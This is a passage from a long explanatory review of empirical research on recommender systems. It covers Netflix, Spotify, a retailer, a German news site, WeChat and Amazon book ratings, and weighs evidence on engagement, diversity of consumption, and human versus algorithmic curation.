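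Many MovieLens members treated a recommendation as a reason to read the synopsis or watch the trailer, which complicates the worry about human judgement. But everyone in the experiment had rated more than 100 films, and people who rate that many may check recommendations more than most viewers do. In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a later version of the study, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced viewers.

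The researchers also found that members were surer what to expect from a film if they had already watched similar ones, just as someone who has seen *The Godfather* has a fair idea what *Part II* will be like. Having similar films recommended to them did not make them surer. If this holds more generally, a recommendation changes someone's wider taste only once they have watched the film.

### Netflix's model of a viewing decision

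Five of the six researchers who built Zielnicki and colleagues' demand model work for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it. The sixth, Aridor, was a paid contractor. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis without Netflix's data.

The researchers wanted to know how much of a title's audience comes from people's own taste and how much from Netflix recommending it. The two are hard to separate in viewing records because the software recommends titles to the people most likely to want them anyway. Economists usually use prices to help measure demand, but a subscriber pays the same whatever they watch.

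The model covers about 2 million American members over 35 days in early 2025, and the roughly 7,000 titles available to them. Each day, a member either watches one title or watches nothing. (For people who watched several, the researchers picked one at random.) Every title gets a score for that member on that day, which adds up three parts:

- the member's taste for the title, which multiplies two lists of numbers as matrix factorization does
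- a bonus if Netflix recommends the title, which depends on the title and on where it appears (the large billboard, the first 25 positions or the first 100)
- a random part, for everything the model can't predict

Ordinary matrix factorization represents each person with a fixed list of numbers. This model recalculates the list from everything the member has watched so far, so a run of sports films changes its predictions. It isn't given genres or casts, and learned from viewing alone that *Despicable Me 4* is close to *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and far from *A Man in Full*.

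To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, with "watch nothing" scoring 0. If a member has only two options, a crime series that scores −1 and a baking show that scores −2, the results are 0.37, 0.14 and 1. The chances are therefore 24% for the crime series, 9% for the baking show and 67% for nothing. If Netflix puts the baking show on the billboard and the bonus is worth 1, the show's score rises to −1, and the chances become 21% for each title and 58% for nothing. The baking show gains 12 percentage points, of which 3 come from the crime series and 9 from evenings when the member would have watched nothing.

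To estimate the bonus, the researchers needed cases where Netflix recommended a title to one person and not to another with the same taste. Netflix creates such cases because its software includes some random choices on the home page to gather data on what people like. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that once they account for all the information the software had about a member, the remaining differences in recommendations are effectively random. This is a strong assumption, and they tested the model's predictions against a real experiment.

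In the five-week experiment, Netflix assigned members to eight groups of about a million each. Each group's home page showed more titles of one kind, such as series, and fewer of the others. Some members then watched less of what Netflix had cut back, and the researchers could see which other titles they watched instead, or whether they watched nothing. The researchers fitted the model using only members whose home pages hadn't changed, then used it to predict these shifts. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real results, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

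So the model is good at predicting what people do when Netflix makes changes to part of the home page that are about as large as those in its routine tests. The researchers then used it to predict the effect of replacing all the recommendations on the page, a much larger change, and no experiment checked those predictions.

### What Netflix would lose with other recommendations

Zielnicki and colleagues simulated replacing the current system with random titles, the same list of hits for everyone, or a basic version of the matrix factorization that Netflix used around 2015. They measured engagement as the chance that a member watches anything on a given day.

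| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing (HHI) |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

Compared with random titles, showing the hits recovers 4 of the 16 points, decade-old personalisation recovers another 8, and Netflix's work since then recovers the last 4. According to Zielnicki and colleagues, internal estimates suggest that losing those last 4 points would cost Netflix about as much as replacing matrix factorization with a list of hits would have cost in 2015. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt put the 2015 loss at more than $1 billion a year.

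The matrix factorization in this comparison was not tuned and is not the exact system Netflix once ran, so a well-tuned version might lose less than 4%. The other two losses are probably underestimated, because the bonus reflects members' trust in Netflix's current rows, and people who kept seeing random titles there would presumably stop looking.

Dividing 1 by the Herfindahl index gives the number of equally watched titles that would produce the same concentration. If that number were 200 under today's system, it would fall to about 140 with a list of hits and 145 with matrix factorization, but rise only to 205 with random titles. Today's system therefore spreads viewing nearly as widely as random titles would, and loses far less engagement. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers* (2026), Aridor suggests that systems from ten years ago "did have this clustering problem", which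 fits Kowald's results with older algorithms.

### Why recommended titles do well

The researchers also used the model to study why people watch recommended titles so much more than other titles. They compared the chance that a member watches a title Netflix recommended to them with the chance that an average member watches the same title without a recommendation. They then split the gap into three parts. The table shows these parts for an imaginary title. I chose the starting figure of 10 viewers and calculated the rest from the shares in the study.

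| Part of the gap | Share | Viewers per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Average member, no recommendation | | 10 |
| Selection: the chosen members like the title more anyway | 51.3% | +151 |
| Exposure: what a recommendation does to an average member | 6.8% | +20 |
| Targeting: the extra effect on the chosen members | 41.9% | +123 |
| Chosen members, with the recommendation | | 304 |

Recommending a title to an average member triples the chance that they watch it, but the chance is still tiny. Most of the gap comes from choosing the right members to recommend it to. Of the 304 viewers here, 161 would have watched without the recommendation, and the other 143, a little under half, watched because of it. That share is well above the quarter that Sharma and colleagues estimated for clicks on Amazon's simpler recommendations.

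The targeting share depends partly on how the researchers built the model. They gave each title the same bonus for every member, so the model can't represent people who are unusually easy or hard to persuade. The chosen members still respond more, because under the formula the same bonus has a larger effect on someone who already likes the title. A bonus of 1 raises a 1% chance to 2.7%, but a 10% chance to 23%. This is plausible, since a nudge works better on someone who is half interested, but it makes the 41.9% a less direct measurement than the 0.86 correlation might suggest.

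Targeting helped moderately popular titles the most, because they have a sizeable audience that wouldn't come across them on its own. Hits gain less because almost everyone already knows about them and many people like them, and very obscure titles may be too niche for the software to find their audience. Aridor told Kellogg Insight that a deep catalogue makes business sense for Netflix because it can match moderately popular titles with the right viewers. Children's titles also gained more than others, and series gained slightly more than films.

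### Two months of updates

Netflix has also tested directly which titles gain from recommendations. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, followed 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommendation software as it was at the start, while the other received every update Netflix released during the 60 days, as most subscribers did. Companies call this a holdback, because they hold back updates from some users to measure the updates' combined effect. All the researchers worked for Netflix during the project.

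In these routine updates, engineers changed the design and training of the ranking software, adjusted the weights given to plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings, added specialised rankers for particular screens, and improved the input data. None of the updates was meant to favour hits or obscure titles, so any shift between them was a by-product.

The researchers sorted titles by how often both groups played them. They call the top 5% superstars, the next 45% the middle tail, and the bottom 50% the long tail. In a catalogue of 7,000 titles, that would make about 350 superstars and 3,150 middle-tail titles, so "moderately popular" is a broad category.

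With the updates, superstars lost some of their share of recommendations, mostly to the middle tail, while the long tail's share hardly changed. Viewing moved in the same direction. The Herfindahl index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. In the terms used earlier, 200 equally recommended titles would become 212, and 200 equally watched titles would become about 202. Viewing changes less than recommendations do because people also search, continue series they have started, and pick out the hits that are still on the page.

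Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with popularity bias. When the software can't predict what someone wants, it recommends a hit. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 viewers, 600 would most like a hit, 350 a middling title and 50 an obscure one. The software correctly identifies half of the 350 and a fifth of the 50, and recommends the hit to everyone else. That makes 815 recommendations for the hit, 175 for the middling title and 10 for the obscure one. If an update raises both shares by ten percentage points, the figures become 775, 210 and 15. The middling title gains 35 recommendations and the obscure one only 5, because more people wanted the middling title to begin with.

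This explanation fits the results but isn't independent evidence for them, because the researchers assume in their formal model that moderately popular titles gain most from better software. They argue that the assumption holds for a mature system like Netflix's, where the software already matches hits to viewers well and obscure titles still generate too little data. It might not hold for a new service with few users.

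The result also conflicts with a popular theory that easier searching helps hits and niche products at the expense of everything in the middle. At Netflix the middle grew, which benefits the makers of mid-sized films and series. Two months of better software hardly helped those at the bottom of the catalogue.

### More viewing, with mixed signs of better viewing

Subscribers who got the updates watched 0.37% more hours, made 0.62% more plays and tried 1.2% more titles. For someone who watches two hours a day, 0.37% is 27 seconds a day. Across the 97 billion hours people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026, it would be about 360 million hours, which gives a company a reason to make such updates.

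The number of days on which people watched anything rose by 0.21%. Aridor and colleagues compare this with the 4% that their model predicts Netflix would lose by going back ten years, and note that two months of work delivered about 5% of that. But two months is less than 2% of ten years, and 60 such gains would add up to more than 12%. These may have been two unusually good months, gains like these may fade or overlap, or the model's 4% may be too low.

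Whether people liked what they watched is less clear. Subscribers with the updates watched 1.3% more titles for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes (or to the end, if the title was shorter), and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of played titles that reached 30 minutes was lower, as was the share that got a thumbs-up. The shares reaching 15 and 45 minutes didn't change, and neither did the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down.

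Both results can be true at once. Someone who used to enjoy 10 of the 12 titles they started might now enjoy 11 of 14, which is more titles but a smaller share. Aridor and colleagues found that people tend to watch their best matches first and like later ones less, so a system that gets people to watch more will lower their average enjoyment. They tried to correct for this but could not establish whether the titles people switched to were better or worse than the old ones.

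None of these measures shows how much better off people are. Zielnicki and colleagues say they make no precise claims about the value of recommendations to users. They do argue that engagement and variety go along with long-term satisfaction and with people keeping their subscriptions, which is evidence about what is good for Netflix and, more loosely, for its members. Neither research team asked subscribers whether they were glad to have watched more.

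An experiment like this also can't show what happens when the whole audience gets the new software. Unlike Music Lab's separate worlds, Netflix's two groups read the same news and talk to the same friends. If the updates helped start a craze, subscribers without them would hear about it too, so its effect wouldn't show up in the comparison. Aridor told Kellogg Insight that a mid-sized title sometimes reaches enough of the right people that their conversations make it snowball, but that this is rare and hard to predict.

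Most importantly, both groups had a sophisticated recommender system. The 0.37% is the gain from two months of improvements to that system, and it differs by a large factor from the effect of recommendations on viewing.

### The 80% figure and the 16% figure

Most people quote a much bigger number, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's 80% of hours streamed. Filmmaker Magazine told its readers to stop and think about that figure. An article in the online magazine OneZero, reproduced on a Towson University page, lists it alongside Amazon sales and dating apps as a sign that people have less freedom of choice than they believe.

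The 80% figure includes more than people might expect. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt list even the "Continue Watching" row among the recommender system's algorithms, so clicking on episode six of a series there counts towards the figure. Zielnicki and colleagues leave the row out because they don't consider it a recommendation.

The 80% figure is also old. In November 2026, Aridor and colleagues wrote that recommendations drive about 80% of the 97 billion hours watched on Netflix in the first half of that year. The hours come from a July 2026 Netflix shareholder letter, but the 80% comes from the 2015 article.

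Even an up-to-date, narrowly defined version of the 80% figure would measure the share of viewing that starts from a recommendation, whereas the 16% loss is how much less often people would watch anything if recommendations were random.

In the example of the crime series and the baking show, the member has a 42% chance of watching something when the baking show is on the billboard, and half of that viewing comes through the recommendation. Without that placement, the chance would be 33%, about a fifth lower. Viewing would fall by a fifth rather than a half because on some evenings the member would have watched the crime series or found the baking show anyway.

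The baking show itself would lose more than half of its viewers, from 21% to 9%. Recommendations can therefore matter a great deal to a title's makers and to what a person watches, while having much less effect on whether that person watches anything at all. Among people who were recommended a typical title, a little under half of those who watched it wouldn't have done so otherwise. That is the closest figure here to how often people watch something different because of a recommendation, which neither the 80% nor the 16% measures.

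The 16% also doesn't measure the effect of removing recommendations, because random rows still show people a hundred titles, some of which will appeal to them. A Netflix with only a search box might lose far more, at least until people found other ways to choose.

In *Netflix Recommends*, the film scholar Mattias Frey argues that viewers trust and use recommendation systems less than either admirers or critics assume, and already draw on many sources when choosing what to watch. That is compatible with the model's estimate that people would still watch on 84% as many days if the recommendations were random. But people may underestimate how much a home page affects them. Someone who heard about a series from a friend, forgot about it, and then saw it on the home page billboard would probably credit the friend.

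## Spotify and an online retailer: whether recommendations narrow what people consume

Aridor and colleagues found that better recommendations at Netflix moved some viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. That result combines everyone's viewing, so it doesn't show whether each subscriber now watches a wider or narrower range. Experiments at Spotify and a North American retailer measured both individual and aggregate diversity, with opposite results.

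### Wider for each person, narrower for the market

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) argued in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* that collaborative filtering can lead shoppers toward hits, because it can't recommend products that have little sales history. Many people had expected recommendation software to lead shoppers to niche products instead. Shoppers may not notice that the software often leads similar people to the same products, because each of them keeps discovering products that are new to them.

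In an illustration from *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, four people each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender system then leads all four to consume both A and B. Each person's Herfindahl index falls from 1 to 0.5, so everyone's consumption is more varied. But the index for the whole market rises from 0.25 to 0.5, because nobody consumes C or D any more.

To show how a market becomes concentrated, Fleder and Hosanagar modelled a group of similar customers who arrive one at a time and buy one of two products, white or black. For example, each customer might choose white 70% of the time without help. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and half the customers follow the recommendation. When white is ahead, that half buys white, as do 70% of the other half, so the next customer has an 85% chance of buying it. When white is behind, only 70% of the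 other half buy it, so the chance is 35%.

In the long run, white therefore ends up with either 85% or 35% of sales. Fleder and Hosanagar calculate that the first outcome happens 73% of the time. In the other 27%, a few early sales give black a permanent lead, although most customers would have preferred white. As with the marginal majority effect, only which option is ahead matters. On average, the market is more concentrated than it would be without recommendations.

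The model leaves out the main benefit of recommendations, which is helping people find products that suit them better, because all its customers have the same tastes and know both products. It also covers only one group, and different groups can settle on different products. If white takes 85% of sales in one group and black takes 85% in another group of the same size, each group's sales are concentrated but the two products sell equally well overall.

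Fleder and Hosanagar also ran a more realistic simulation, in which shoppers at first know only some of the products and can learn of others through recommendations. They found that even a system that gives popular products less weight may not make sales more diverse. But they noted that diversity can rise if recommendations replace a best-seller list, which favours popular products even more strongly. The Spotify experiment made roughly that replacement.

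### The retailer trial

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a randomised experiment with 1,138,238 customers and 82,290 products at a large North American retailer. To test whether recommendations narrow what people buy, it compared collaborative filtering of the "customers who bought this also bought" kind with no recommendations.

Sales were less diverse with recommendations, across a wide range of product categories. The effect was larger when recommendations were based on purchases than on page views. One likely reason is that people look at many more products than they buy, so purchase records contain less information about obscure products. Each customer's own range of products stayed about the same or widened, as Fleder and Hosanagar had said it could.

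Niche products can sell more even when sales diversity falls. Suppose a hit sells 100 units and a niche product sells 10. If recommendations raise those figures to 130 and 11, the niche product's share of their combined sales drops from 9.1% to 7.8%, even though it sells one more unit.

### Podcasts on Spotify

Spotify ran its experiment to get more people listening to podcasts. Holtz and colleagues analysed 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app showed each of them a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home page. In one group, software picked ten podcasts for each person based on their music listening and demographic details. Each person in the other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own age group, gender and country.

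The personalised row raised podcast streams by 29%, from a low base of about 8 per 100 people. All of the increase came from people who would otherwise have played nothing. Those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts than if they had been shown the popular ones.

The researchers measured individual diversity by how evenly each person's listening was spread across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. They used Shannon entropy, which is 0 if all the listening falls into one category and rises as it spreads more evenly over several. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with the personalised row.

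This comparison isn't fully random, because the personalised row attracted extra listeners who may have had different habits. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either row, and found a similar fall of 11.3%. They inferred who those people were from age, gender and length of membership, so this estimate is less certain than the 29%. When everyone in the experiment is included, with people who played nothing scored as 0, the personalised row instead raised diversity by 21%, because more people listened.

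The category tags can also distort the measure of diversity. Podcast makers choose their own tags, and the researchers split each stream equally among a show's tags. A listener who plays one episode of *World's Best Parents*, which has four tags, gets an entropy of 1.39, while a listener who plays two different shows tagged only as true crime gets 0. The people who listened only because of the personalised row played about 1.5 podcasts each, so some of the fall in diversity may just mean that the software picked shows with fewer tags, but the researchers couldn't tell how much.

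Meanwhile, listeners became less like one another. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the average rose by 6%. Streams also spread more evenly across shows, with the Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most popular podcasts falling from 0.69 to 0.64. So individual diversity fell and aggregate diversity rose, the reverse of what happened at the retailer.

People with the personalised row also played 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search and their library, and this listening was slightly less varied too. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may influence what people look for on their own. A simpler explanation is that some people found a show in the row and later went back to it through their library.

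### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Retailer | Spotify podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| What the comparison group saw | No recommendations | Popular podcasts |
| What the software learned from | Purchases or page views | Music listening and demographic details |
| Each person's range | About the same or wider | Narrower |
| Everyone's consumption together | More concentrated | More spread out |

Holtz and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree partly because the retailer trial counted products and their own study counted categories. That can't explain the aggregate results, because Spotify's podcast streams also became more evenly spread across individual shows.

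The comparison groups explain the difference better. Without the recommendations being tested, the retailer's customers would have browsed with none, while Spotify's subscribers would have seen the same few hits as everyone of their age, gender and country. Almost any personalised list would spread listening more widely than that. In Netflix's model, too, a list of hits concentrates viewing much more than personalised recommendations do. If Spotify had compared its personalised row with no row, aggregate diversity might have risen less, or even fallen.

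How diversity was measured and when recommendations appeared may both have affected the results for individuals. A shopper who buys gloves and then adds a recommended hat has widened their range. Spotify's row disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast, so it mostly influenced which podcast people tried first. Software that predicts someone's tastes well from their music will suggest podcasts close to one interest, while a list of hits covers several interests. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed.

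### Chosen and recommended music

Everyone in that experiment was new to podcasts, but most listening on Spotify is to music, where people already have habits. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), Anderson, Maystre and colleagues studied more than 100 million paying subscribers, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019.

The Spotify study measured diversity by how similar a person's songs were, so a funk song and a Gregorian chant count as more varied than two Beatles songs. Software used more than 850 million playlists to place every song on a kind of map with 40 dimensions, where songs that often appear in the same playlists sit close together. Someone whose songs cluster tightly is a specialist, and someone whose songs are scattered is a generalist.

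The researchers then split each person's listening into self-directed and programmed listening. Self-directed listening included songs people searched for, saved or played from playlists that they or other users had made. Programmed listening came from personalised playlists, radio stations generated from a song, and Spotify's own curated playlists. Almost everyone's programmed listening was less varied than their self-directed listening. People whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 played relatively more from their own playlists, and less from programmed ones, than people whose listening had narrowed.

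This evidence can't show that recommendations narrow anyone's taste. Someone might put on an automatic jazz station while working and search for everything else. Their programmed listening would be all jazz, but without the station they might have played one jazz album over and over. Anderson and colleagues similarly suggest that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and choose for themselves when they want to explore. The link over time has the same problem, because someone may start building playlists after becoming curious about new music.

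Their programmed category also mixes algorithms with human editors. *Follow the guides* (2021) examined the two separately in music streaming and found that they can have opposite effects on the variety of a person's listening, depending on the type of listener.

Among people who listened a similar amount, generalists, who listen to a wider variety of music, were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year, and those on the free version were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. If variety causes people to stay, a system that raises plays while narrowing taste could cost Spotify money in the long run. But variety may not be the cause, since enthusiastic music fans may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions. A person's diversity score was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart, which suggests that much of it reflects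 the listener.

Anderson and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, changing the order of songs in playlists devoted to particular decades. Ranking songs by similarity to a person's taste, instead of by popularity, raised streams by 26% among specialists and 10% among generalists. The researchers measured streams and skips, so the experiment shows who responds most to this kind of recommendation but not whether it narrows their listening. A company that judged its software by streams alone would see the biggest gains from giving specialists more of what they already play.

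### What happens over time

Two weeks of podcast recommendations is too short a period to show a feedback loop. The simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues covers two years of shopping and music, and suggests another reason why studies disagree.

At the end of the two years, simulated people who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption than those who followed them less, especially in music. Yet every group's consumption had become less varied over that time. A researcher comparing the groups on the last day would conclude that recommendations widen people's choices, while one following a single group from the start would see its choices narrow. Barlacchi and colleagues argue that this largely explains the pattern Fleder and Hosanagar described.

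Some of the narrowing reflects the simulated people's own habits, but the way the researchers measured it also matters. They used the Gini coefficient of each person's consumption across the items that person had already bought or played, which measures how evenly people divide their choices, not how many different things they choose. Suppose someone buys coffee, soap and batteries once each, for a score of 0. If their record later shows coffee ten times, and soap, batteries, shampoo and a light bulb once each, they have bought five products instead of three, but their score has risen to 0.51, which counts as less diverse.

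The results also differed by type of product. In the Amazon data, three of the eight systems more than doubled the overlap between different people's purchases when everyone followed the recommendations. In the Last.fm music data, the largest increase was about 15%. Last.fm listeners had a much larger and more scattered set of options, and the most popular music gained plays mainly because existing fans played it more.

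Experiments on real services can also reveal a feedback loop if researchers keep measuring use after a change ends. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a major short-video platform's campaign to get people to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed higher, but only for a randomly chosen group. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

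Luo and colleagues think the software had been showing some people too few celebrity videos. If one in every 1,000 videos a platform shows someone is about a celebrity, and that person watches 100 videos a day, the platform gets one chance every ten days to learn whether they like celebrity videos, and may never collect enough evidence to revise its recommendations. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the software kept recommending related videos afterwards.

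The campaign increased how much people watched. The researchers also tracked which kinds of videos appeared in people's feeds, but their main results concern use, so they don't establish whether viewing became more varied overall. The experiment suggests that a feed can stay narrow because the software has never tested other kinds of videos, even if the viewer would enjoy them.

At Spotify, by contrast, the effects of the personalised podcast row shrank quickly after the two weeks, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that people return to their usual habits, and that a company can reverse an unwanted effect on variety. The design of the two experiments may explain the difference. Spotify calculated its podcast recommendations before the experiment began and didn't update them, while the video platform's software kept learning from its users. A test with fixed recommendations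 can show whether two weeks of suggestions change people's habits, but it leaves out changes in the software that could make a narrower range last.

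## Human editors, critics and friends compared with algorithms

Researchers have used news, jokes and books to test whether a person who chooses for others, such as an editor, a critic or a friend, adds anything that software lacks. The experiments at Netflix, Spotify and the retailer don't show this, because they compared recommendation software with other software, with a list of hits, or with nothing.

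### An editor and an algorithm on the same page

From December 2017 to May 2018, one of Germany's largest news sites let an algorithm choose the fourth article on its home page during randomly selected visits (Claussen, Peukert and Sen 2021, *The Editor and the Algorithm*). Normally, every reader saw the page's roughly 80 articles in the same order, chosen by a human editor. The algorithm used the reader's past clicks and what everyone else was reading to predict which topic the reader was most likely to click on, then moved up an article on that topic. The typical pick came from ten places further down the page.

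Across all visits, the fourth position got 1.1% fewer clicks with the algorithm than with the editor. But when the researchers compared visits by the same reader, the position got about 4% more clicks with the algorithm than without it. That comparison excludes people who visited only once, about whom the software had no data.

The editor did better for readers with up to three earlier visits. The algorithm overtook the editor at around five visits, and by 50 it was getting 18.5% more clicks. After that, more data hardly helped. For people whose interests were close to the average, the algorithm matched the editor even with no personal data. For people with unusual interests, it started out worse but improved more as it collected data on them.

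A programming error showed how quickly the data became outdated. The code that loaded recent clicks had the year 2017 written into it, so from 1 to 6 January 2018 the algorithm received no new personal data, while the editor worked as usual. During those six days, the algorithm got 11% fewer clicks than the editor, and its performance worsened each day. Readers with a long history on the site were less affected.

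The editor also did better when the news was surprising, for example when talks to form a German government took an unexpected turn or German athletes won gold at the Winter Olympics. The software updated its predictions once a day and relied on clicks to identify important stories, while an editor could recognize one from the first report.

These results suggest using both editors and algorithms. In the version published in *Management Science*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of the two could raise clicks by up to 13%, but they did not test that combination in an experiment.

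The experiment measured clicks, but an editor may put an article fourth because readers ought to know about it. Claussen and colleagues reply that advertising pays for this site and that its editors watch the click figures closely. If the editors did care about something else, the experiment exaggerates the algorithm's advantage, because only the algorithm was choosing articles purely for clicks.

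The algorithm also depended on the editor, who selected the 80 articles it could choose from and controlled the first three positions on every visit. This makes the study's estimate of the savings from automation doubtful, because it assumes that software could order the whole page and gain 3.75% more clicks everywhere. That would bring in about $18,270 a month, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist's salary. The fourth position gets only about 3% of the site's clicks, so by the same arithmetic the gain there is worth about $550 a month.

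### Friends, spouses and jokes

*Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends* describes recommender systems as a technological substitute for asking friends what to read. Collaborative filtering relies on the preferences of strangers. Friends should have an advantage, since they know more about a person than a record of past choices shows.

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared how well people and software predict which jokes someone will find funny, a task people ought to do well. According to *It's No Joke*, a summary of the study, the researchers used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. People predicted their partners' reactions, while the software used data on how others had reacted to the jokes. The software predicted better than strangers, friends or family.

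One likely reason is that some jokes are funnier than others. If 80% of people laugh at one joke and 30% at another, those two figures alone are enough to predict most people's reactions correctly. A wife knows her husband's sense of humour, but she hasn't seen how thousands of other people reacted to the same joke.

People were still reluctant to rely on the software. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that a person's reasoning is easier to understand. A friend can say "you'll like this, it's like that thing your uncle says", while a predicted score comes with no reason. People may value the reason even when the friend's prediction is less accurate.

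Recommendation algorithms seem to have more trouble with people whose tastes are unusual. *Recommendation as Generalization* cites a 2008 study in which even strangers could predict the tastes of people with atypical profiles better than a recommender system could. The German news site's algorithm also struggled at first with readers far from the average.

MovieLens members, however, predicted their own film ratings better than software did. Together, the two studies suggest that software may predict what someone likes better than their spouse can, but not as well as they can themselves. This ranking is tentative because one study used films and the other used jokes.

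A friend can also help by suggesting something a person would never have looked for. In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) tested this over two weeks on 2.1 million users of the Chinese social network WeChat. One group saw articles chosen by software. A second saw articles their contacts had shared, with signs of the contacts' endorsement, and a third saw shared articles without those signs. The researchers sorted articles into 60 topics and counted an article as new to a reader who had not clicked on anything on its topic in the previous month.

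Friends' shares showed people new topics about 1.3% more often than the software did. But people were less likely to click on them, so the articles they opened were 2.8% more likely to be on a new topic when the software had chosen them than when friends had and no endorsements were shown. Showing endorsements closed about a quarter of that gap.

Readers in all three groups preferred familiar subjects, and their odds of clicking on an article were roughly half as high if its topic was new. Software can look for the unfamiliar article each reader is most likely to open, whereas a friend shares the same article with everyone. The measured differences are small, but the gap may be somewhat larger, because WeChat filled in with software's choices whenever a reader ran out of articles from friends. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Tencent, which owns WeChat.

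### Book critics and star ratings

Newspaper critics are experts who review only a few books, while Amazon's customers collectively rate nearly all of them. Reimers and Waldfogel (2021), in *Digitization and Pre-purchase Information*, compared the value of critics' reviews and star ratings to readers, using daily Amazon sales ranks for 10,641 titles in 2018.

The researchers measured a review's effect by comparing the book's sales rank just before and just after the review appeared. To measure the effect of star ratings, they used the separate ratings that the same book has on Amazon's American, Canadian and British sites. If a book's rating rises in Canada but not in Britain, and its Canadian sales then improve relative to its British ones, the rating probably caused the difference. Amazon publishes sales ranks but not sales figures, so they converted ranks into sales using known figures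 for best-sellers.

In the five days after a *New York Times* review, a book sold about 55% more copies, or roughly 80% more if the newspaper also put it on its recommended list. The effect faded within about two weeks and raised sales over the year by only 2.8%. Reviews in the other newspapers studied had much smaller effects. A 10% higher star rating, such as 4.4 instead of 4.0, raised sales by about 6% on average, and by more when many people had rated the book.

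Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and its price, because higher sales don't show that readers are better off. Suppose a novel costs $15. A reader who expects $20 worth of enjoyment but gets only $10 loses $5 by buying it, so a low rating that puts her off is worth $5 to her. A reader who would get $19 worth but expects only $12 gains $4 if a high rating persuades him to buy.

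| | Professional reviews | Amazon stars |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to US readers in 2018, all books | $3.2 million | $35.8 million |
| Gain on professionally reviewed books only | $3.2 million | $1.7 million |

Critics' reviews were worth about twice as much as star ratings for the books that critics cover. Stars were worth eleven times as much overall because critics cover so few books. The *New York Times* reportedly reviews 1% of those it receives. Reviews were worth more than stars in political and social science, but stars were worth over 300 times as much in crime fiction and cooking, which newspapers rarely review. Still, $35.8 million is only about 12 cents for each printed book Amazon sold in the United States.

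The estimate that star ratings are worth eleven times as much to readers as professional reviews depends on how well readers would choose without stars. Reimers and Waldfogel assume that readers would predict a book's rating from its publisher, genre and author's record, which together explain about a third of the variation in ratings. Readers would have to predict more than 80% of that variation for stars to be worth no more than reviews. The researchers also simulated asking friends who had read the book, by drawing individual ratings at random. If every reader could ask ten such friends, stars would still be worth six times as much as professional reviews. With twenty friends, they would be worth three times as much, though few people know twenty readers of the same obscure novel.

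Critics still influenced book sales despite star ratings. The effect of a *New York Times* review on sales of books the paper named "notable" stayed about the same between 2004 and 2016, then more than doubled in 2018, perhaps because the paper had gained many digital subscribers.

The two groups also seem to serve somewhat different readers. People who had rated at least one professionally reviewed book gave reviewed books an average of 4.34 stars and books that critics had ignored 4.30, so critics pointed them to books they liked more, but only by 0.04 stars. Everyone else gave the ignored books 4.50. A single average hides such differences in taste, as it did in Bohren's quiz market. The estimates also assume that star ratings are genuine, although sellers buy some of them.

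### Whether algorithms flatten taste

The best-known argument that algorithms are damaging taste comes from *Filterworld* (2024), a book by the *New Yorker* writer Kyle Chayka. The Spectator's *Have we all become slaves to algorithms* quotes his definition of flatness, "homogenisation, but also a reduction into simplicity". In Fresh Air's *How social media algorithms 'flatten' our culture by making decisions for us* (2024), he says that feeds make audiences passive by showing them things they will tolerate and not click away from. Artists then adapt their work to the feeds, for example by putting a catchy hook at the start of a song. His favourite example is independent coffee shops, where he kept finding the same white tiles, reclaimed wood and fiddle-leaf figs in Tokyo, Berlin and Los Angeles.

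Chayka thinks deciding what to give attention to is part of having taste, so people lose something when software decides for them, even if it guesses right. He complains that an Amazon camera called the Echo Look scored his outfits without explaining why. MPR News' *In 'Filterworld,' only you can save yourself from bad taste* (2024) calls the choice between algorithms and human tastemakers the central dilemma of his book. But Chayka told Fresh Air that the old gatekeepers, such as magazine editors, record executives and radio DJs, had their own biases and tended to block people who didn't fit their vision.

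Chayka's critics start from that concession. Reason's *Filterworld Is a Confused Critique of Algorithms* challenges his comparison with the past, when the alternative was a few radio stations, three television networks and a local newspaper. Shops and broadcasters have limited shelves and airtime, so they choose what will sell to many people. The largest physical bookshops carry about 200,000 titles, old and new, while American publishers issued 280,000 new e-books in 2012, by Reimers and Waldfogel's count. On this view, recommendations and ratings serve people whose tastes the old gatekeepers ignored.

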